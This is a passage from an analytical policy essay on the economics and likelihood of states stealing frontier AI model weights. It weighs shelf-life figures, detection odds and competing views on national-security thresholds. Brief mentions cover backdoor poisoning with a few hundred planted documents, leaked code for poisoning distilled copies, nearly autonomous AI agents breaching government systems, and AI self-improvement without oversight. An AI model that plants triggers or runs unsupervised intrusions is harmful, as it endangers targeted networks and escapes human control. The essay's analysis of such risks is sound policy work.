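When the copy arrives, the advantage is worth V × (L − D) ÷ L a month, and it shrinks to zero over the remaining L − D months. The total is half the product of those two numbers. If L is 20 years and the operation takes three years, the thief gets about 72% of what an immediate copy would be worth, compared with 39% if L is eight months and the operation takes three months.

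Mythos Preview is a good test case because estimates of its shelf life vary widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese service valued the model's advantage at $6 million a month and needed three months to copy it. The operation costs $10 million, the upper limit for RAND's OC4.

| Shelf life | Basis for the estimate | Value of the theft | Result after the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
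| 5 months | Anthropic's claim that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had Mythos-class abilities in September | $2.4 million | Large loss |
| 8 months | April forecast by the group Sentinel of when an open-weight model would match Mythos | $9.4 million | Roughly break-even |
| 11 months | scaling01's projection for Chinese models | $17.5 million | Clear gain |

The decision depends on how long it will take an open-weight model to match the stolen one, which the service can't know in advance. Sentinel's average forecast for a match was 15 December 2026, according to a reader of its blog who quoted it, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028, or about one month to almost 26 months after Anthropic announced the model. Other models may lose their advantage sooner. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the downloadable GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models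 like Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and researchers were still using Opus 4.8 to look for software flaws in July.

For a service already inside a laboratory's network, D could be close to zero, which would make even the model with a five-month shelf life worth $15 million. A service therefore has reason to gain access early and wait for a model worth stealing, so the first sign of serious interest may be an intrusion in which nothing valuable is taken.

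Alternatives to theft reduce V. A service can use a closed model through false accounts, train its own model on the closed model's answers, or download a Chinese model. If these alternatives provided two-thirds of the stolen copy's value, V would fall to $2 million a month, and the theft would lose money even with an 11-month shelf life. A commenter in *How did Leopold do*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's predictions, suggests that China may not have stolen weights because distillation is cheaper and easier in the short term.

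Closing off those alternatives would make theft more attractive. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. On the same invented figures, a theft would be worth about $20 million if the model stayed useful for 12 months and $55 million if it stayed useful for 24. A state that can't train frontier models has even fewer alternatives. According to the Manifold question about Russia, the country makes no AI chips of its own, so stealing a model would let it use its few chips to run copies.

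The model also has to be worth far more before a service would make stealing it a top priority. With an eight-month shelf life and a three-month operation, a theft that used the full OC5 budget of $1 billion would break even only if the service valued the advantage at about $640 million a month. That seems implausible for a model that is mainly a better hacking tool, but more plausible for one that automates AI research, because the thief would keep part of the gain after the model was out of date. This is the main reason Aschenbrenner and Dean both expected the most determined efforts once AI could do much of the research. If research automation matters less than they expected, states would probably make weights a top priority later, if at all.

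### Signs of interest in 2026

The head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, came closest to discussing the subject in public. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen wrote about AI risks in a Chinese government journal in September, naming Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

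The article shows that Chen, whose ministry is one of the agencies most likely to attempt a theft, is paying attention to particular closed models. It is weak evidence that he wants their weights, because an official asking for money to defend Chinese networks would write much the same thing, and Chen also complained about closed-source AI and foreign export controls.

There is better evidence that states and hackers could use such a model immediately. Recorded Future News obtained leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support them. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates. The case shows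 demand for AI that can help with hacking, but also that people can get much of that help through ordinary accounts.

The New York Times reported in December on approaches to AI companies' staff and on the disbanding of an American strike force against technology theft. Recruiting an employee is one of the methods on RAND's list, and it is an early step that would precede a theft. But a recruiter might be after research methods or just want to hire someone. Alfozan, the engineer arrested over the recorders at OpenAI, has no publicly known link to a foreign government. The end of the strike force is not evidence of foreign intentions, though it may make investigators less likely to catch a thief.

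Hacking activity linked to China also rose 150% overall in 2024, according to findings by the security company CrowdStrike reported in The Cipher Brief. CrowdStrike has described these hackers targeting technology firms, which include AI laboratories. But hackers have many other reasons to break into such firms, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the activity is aimed at weights.

The December warning about encryption may have done more to change priorities than any of these. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The NSA did not name any companies in its own statement. If foreign services believe Gupta's account, they know which two companies to target for a code-breaking method.

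These signs make it likely that some states are interested in frontier models. None of them shows that a state has made stealing weights a top priority, and the public evidence would probably look much the same a few months before such a decision as a few months after.

### What the lack of known cases can tell

A theft of weights should be easier to notice than a leaked idea because the file is so large. Dean expected frontier weights to take up about eight terabytes by December 2026. But copying that much over two months requires only about 12 megabits a second, less than many ultra-high-definition video streams use, and a thief could split the transfer across several connections. A data centre that sends out a lot of traffic might miss it, while one that limits outgoing connections probably wouldn't.

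Other intrusions have lasted a long time. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that states find dozens of unknown software flaws a year that take seven years on average to detect. The Next Web reported that Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover its contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview.

In a January 2025 session, ten participants estimated a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Dean adjusted the estimate up slightly and assumed that the government would find out in that time. Even then, the government might keep the theft secret to protect its sources or to watch what the thief did next. The participants also estimated only a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently bring security up to SL5 within six months of discovering that China had stolen a model with top scores on a hacking benchmark.

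The effect of silence on a forecast depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose that in November 2024 a forecaster saw a 75% chance of a state theft before 2030, spread evenly over the period. By December 2026 the chance that one had already happened would be about 30%, before taking account of the lack of known cases. Let q be that 30%, and let d be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. Then:

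Chance of a hidden theft = q × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − q × d)

If d is 20%, the chance falls only from 30% to about 26%. It falls to 18% if d is 50%, and to 4% if d is 90%. As RAND's interviewees said, top-level state operations rarely become public, so a low value of d seems right for a leading intelligence service. The lack of known cases should therefore reduce the forecaster's estimate only slightly.

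Under the same formula, the result can never exceed q, whatever the value of d, so silence is not a sign of successful espionage, as some people believe. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. The public record neither supports nor disproves this.

The lack of any known theft is better evidence against theft by criminals than by states. A gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, which would risk exposing the theft. A state could run its copy on an isolated network for a few hundred analysts. According to Martin, vulnerability reports had reached record levels by September without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks, which suggests that nobody was using a stolen model to attack on a very large scale. But an intelligence service that used one only against its most valuable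 targets would barely change the totals.

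## The dispute over whether current models have crossed the line

As of December 2026, people largely agree on how the leading models perform in published tests, but not on whether the theft of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5 would already be a national security problem. Some legislators and analysts think it would. Anthropic and some researchers think the models are close to that point but have not reached it. Sceptics think theft would change little because rivals catch up within months, and some security specialists think it is a mistake to wait for models to cross a line. Several people hold more than one of these views because they reach different conclusions about hacking, weapons and the American lead.

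### The argument that it has happened

Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote in an April letter to nine AI companies that a theft of weights would be "more like the PRC stealing a finished AI product" than a blueprint (Banks's office, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

The senators were worried about losing the American lead but did not name any ability that makes a model's theft serious. Their reasoning would have applied equally to GPT-4 in 2023, yet Aschenbrenner, who worries about theft more than most people, thought stealing that model would do little for China.

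Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute also bases his argument on the American lead. In written testimony, he estimated that China was about seven months behind and attributed its companies' successes partly to an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to take American technology. He said what China steals supports its economy and military.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, bases his case on the models' hacking ability. "American AI models are demonstrating transformative cyber capabilities," he said in April, according to SecurityWeek, and he thought it critical to stop China from stealing them. He was promoting a bill to punish distillation, so he counts copying a model through ordinary access as stealing.

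Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the best account of what changed. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission on 30 April that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". He gave three reasons why they were growing:

- The leading models had begun to give their users a practical advantage in hacking.
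- Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it".
- AI companies were holding lists of thousands of software flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

Only the first reason depends on the model's ability. The second means that withholding a dangerous model makes its weights more attractive to a thief. The third would make a laboratory worth breaking into even if the thief never found the weights.

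Lohn also thinks China's incentives are mixed. Its companies compete mainly by offering cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible, and its government blocks American AI services. Chinese officials may also fear that a stolen model is booby-trapped. Studies have found that as few as 250 planted documents can put a hidden trigger in a model, and code that leaked from Anthropic in the spring included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. An intelligence service might therefore hesitate to run a stolen model on its own networks.

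The main weakness in the argument that the line has been crossed is that no stolen weights are known to have caused harm. An open-weight model that matched Astra within weeks would undercut Huizenga's reason for concern. So would evidence that hackers with a model of Astra's ability did no better against well-defended networks than hackers without one. No test result would change Banks's view, because he doesn't rely on one. He might worry less about a theft if China already had equal models, though he would surely find that alarming for other reasons.

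### The argument that the models are close

The clearest example of the view that current models have not crossed the line is Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was close to being able to replace weapons specialists but not yet there. The company takes a similar position on research, where Claude does a growing share of the work but none of it fully autonomously. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned on 4 December about the future danger of letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

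Lohn thinks AI could greatly increase the number of targets Chinese hackers attack, but in April he called that risk "more hypothetical than realized". Woodward and Rogoyski reached a similar conclusion in August. The AI-assisted campaigns they examined had exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and they wrote that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

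Events since April have made Lohn's description look dated. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July attack on Taiwan's government that Dream, an Israeli security firm, called nearly autonomous. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, also found that hackers linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their volume of attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

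These reports are good evidence that AI now helps hackers against real targets. They are much weaker evidence that stealing a closed model has become a national security matter, because Dream could not identify the model used and the hackers TeamT5 described used free ones. More attacks also don't necessarily mean more successful ones.

American officials issued two contrasting statements on encryption on 2 December, a warning from the NSA and a calmer joint statement. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, as saying the two were "answering different questions": whether encryption is safe today, and whether messages stored now will stay secret.

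People outside government were divided too. In a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said the NSA's statement was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall, of an encryption company, said the government was not claiming "the sky is falling".

The same difference in timescale affects judgements about theft. Someone who asks what damage a thief could do with Astra this winter will probably be less worried than someone who asks which of today's secrets it could help expose in ten years.

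Those who say current models are close to the line mostly ask whether AI can replace experts, a question that, like CB-2, leaves out a state that only wants its experts to work faster. Their evidence about weapons and research also comes largely from companies that would have to pay for stronger security if they found a model had crossed the line.

A top score from the experts who test its models for weapons risk should change Anthropic's mind, as should good evidence that AI alone had doubled the pace of research. For Lohn, the relevant evidence would be a large rise in successful intrusions, especially against organisations with good basic security. A published attack that worked on present-day computers would quickly settle the question about encryption.

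### The argument that theft matters less than claimed

If hackers can do so much with free models, a stolen one may add little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that adversaries, especially states, "can match frontier capabilities within months". They conclude that restricting access to models delays them by a few months at most. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, and were mainly discussing limits on what companies may release. But if rivals catch up that quickly, the harm from a theft is limited too.

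They also challenge supporters of such limits to say how far they would go. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce might start by restricting one company's model, then open-weight models, and eventually the movement of researchers. This is a good objection to controls on publication but a weaker one to guarding weights, because a company can protect its own files without limiting what anyone else publishes.

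Distillation also reduces the need for theft, since it doesn't require stolen weights. The NSA, FBI and CISA concluded in September that it was "a core, rather than supplemental, element" of several Chinese companies' strategies and had narrowed the gap at lower cost, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that leading AI researchers gave him two reasons for China's rapid progress, distillation and access to American computing power, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*.

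Beijing rejects the claim that its companies are taking American technology. In April its embassy in Washington opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and said China attached great importance to intellectual property, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The embassy came close to accusing Washington of using security as a pretext. It was responding to accusations of distillation rather than weight theft, and would probably have said much the same whether or not they were true.

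Helen Toner, who now leads the centre where Lohn works, gives the best answer to the sceptics. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she pointed out that distillation speeds up only some stages of building a model, while a thief with the weights gets the whole model and can develop it further.

Toner also doubted that distillation was the main cause of China's progress, and warned against attributing that progress solely to theft, because Chinese scientists are innovative. The House Homeland Security Committee report put much more weight on extraction. If Toner is right, China's lag will probably stay short even with better defences against distillation, and a stolen model will still lose its value quickly.

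Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months, which is an early test of the sceptics' view. Kapoor and Narayanan could no longer say that the gap was only a few months if Chinese models fell a year or more behind after American companies blocked distillation. But if the lag shrank despite those defences, Mahmood would have less reason to fear the loss of any single model.

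### Who gains from alarm

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that commercial incentives also make the danger sound greater than it is. They describe AI developers as commercially fragile because the companies borrow far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. The developers also have little lasting protection from competitors. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 said AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another.

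A company in that position needs to look like the leader. Woodward and Rogoyski think developers do this by publicising small improvements and mixing in announcements designed to create "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", including claims about how dangerous their models are. A developer that warns its model is too good at hacking to release is also telling investors that the model is very good. CBS News reports that Anthropic recently went public, so it now has shareholders to impress as well.

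The incentive may be stronger in the case of theft. If a government treats a company's weights as a national asset, the company may get classified warnings and help with security, and perhaps rules that are harder on its competitors. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whose models it describes as copies.

A company's incentive to exaggerate makes its warning weaker evidence, but doesn't make the warning false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model is dangerous. If companies issue warnings about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, a warning should raise the observer's estimate only to 50%. If an independent test flags 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones, a positive result should raise it to about 86%.

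The incentives argument is therefore weakest for hacking, because the British and American institutes have tested the models themselves. It matters more for research automation and novel weapons, where most of the evidence comes from the developers. Woodward and Rogoyski call the economic part of their argument more speculative than the rest, and they have no example of a company inventing a danger. Rogoyski also took the December encryption warning seriously, telling the Associated Press that AI might reveal new weaknesses in future encryption, though it might also help improve protection.

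People who play down the gap have incentives too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States, and his proposed solution is to sell China more Nvidia chips. The 80,000 Hours podcast points out how well this suits his business. It also calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, but expects China to match it within months. If both claims are right, the theft of a particular model can stop being a national security problem after a while.

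Anthropic has also made unflattering statements about itself, such as its August admission about its security against state hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski's suspicion would be more credible if outside tests repeatedly failed to find the abilities developers had announced.

### The argument for starting before any line

Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, objects to focusing on the theft of whole models. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she said, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She argues that a foreign government could also use details of a company's research, partners and rivals. Such details can be valuable, but her argument would apply to almost any important technology company.

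In 2024, RAND said that the risks from future models "may rise" to the level of national security significance, but did not claim that existing models had reached it. It still recommended investing in security "starting today", because AI might improve faster than companies could learn to protect it. It also suggested that stronger measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed.

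If security takes longer to build than a model's lead lasts, starting the work when the model crosses the line is too late to protect it. Suppose state-level protection takes 24 months to build and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six. By the time the protection is ready, anyone will have been able to download an equivalent model for 18 months. The short lead that sceptics cite is therefore a reason to start building security early, for models that don't exist yet.

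The decision to start early depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the money wasted if the protection turns out to be unnecessary, and H the harm if it is necessary but missing. It is worth starting now if the chance of needing it is greater than:

C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that securing a model unnecessarily would cost $1 billion and that failing to secure one that had crossed the line would do $9 billion in net harm, both invented figures. A 10% chance that a model had crossed the line would then be enough to justify securing it. RAND therefore doesn't have to show that current models have crossed the line, or even that the next ones probably will. If isolating the systems slowed research so much that the cost also reached $9 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. By the same argument, a large enough guess at the harm can justify almost any spending.

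In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the most capable systems at any time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The most capable systems always need enormous resources, so a government can keep track of them. But a model with a given ability costs less to build every year, and eventually one can run on a home computer.

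She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Her suggested preparations for the adaptation buffer include helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

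RAND and Toner disagree less than they appear to. Toner thinks limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous ability are worthwhile, and says her objection does not apply to policies aimed at the most capable systems. She told the Senate that weights were companies' "crown jewels" and that protecting them was "as core to U.S. competitiveness as rapid innovation". She also thinks companies may need legal changes before they can vet and monitor staff properly.

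Preparing society and guarding weights protect against different losses. Better disease monitoring would still be useful after everyone had the stolen model, when guarding the server no longer would be. But disease monitoring could not restore a lead that a rival had taken. Preparing society therefore mainly addresses the hazard test, and of the two, only guarding weights helps with relative advantage.

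The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also puts resilience ahead of denial. Its *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that whether defenders can protect the systems they use is becoming a more important question than whether adversaries can get computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions depend on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat them. However, they acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience, which takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies.

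Other proposals replace the single line with several, or none. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a public scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, modelled on American categories for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months. It would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not a model's value to a rival state, so a model that was far ahead of others but posed none of these hazards would be placed at a low level.

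Lohn suggests requiring specific security measures from companies large enough to afford them, using a spending or revenue test like California's. With this test, nobody would have to measure a model's ability, but a small company with a very dangerous model might escape the rules. If Congress won't pass a law, Lohn thinks CISA might be able to issue directives, as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines and railways.

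RAND's case for urgency would weaken if companies showed that they could build full state-level protection in a few months. OpenAI has done this for only some of it, the barriers around its training clusters. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several dangers arrive within a few years, so she would have reason to put more weight on restricting access if a series of new abilities spread faster than hospitals and power companies could prepare.

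| View | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking and code-breaking | Research automation | Economic or military lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line has been crossed | Developers, for known weapons only and as a precaution | Huizenga; Lohn, on China's growing motive to steal | No clear advocate | Banks and Grassley; Mahmood |
| The models are close | Anthropic, on novel weapons | Lohn, on attacks up to April; the joint agency statement, on encryption | Anthropic | No clear advocate |
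| Theft changes little | Kapoor and Narayanan, because attackers still need materials and skill | Kapoor and Narayanan, because open models are only months behind | Observers who see AI research tools as ordinary software | Kapoor and Narayanan, because states catch up within months |
| Start before any line | RAND, by securing weights; Toner, mainly by preparing society | The same | RAND, by securing weights | RAND and Toner, by securing weights |
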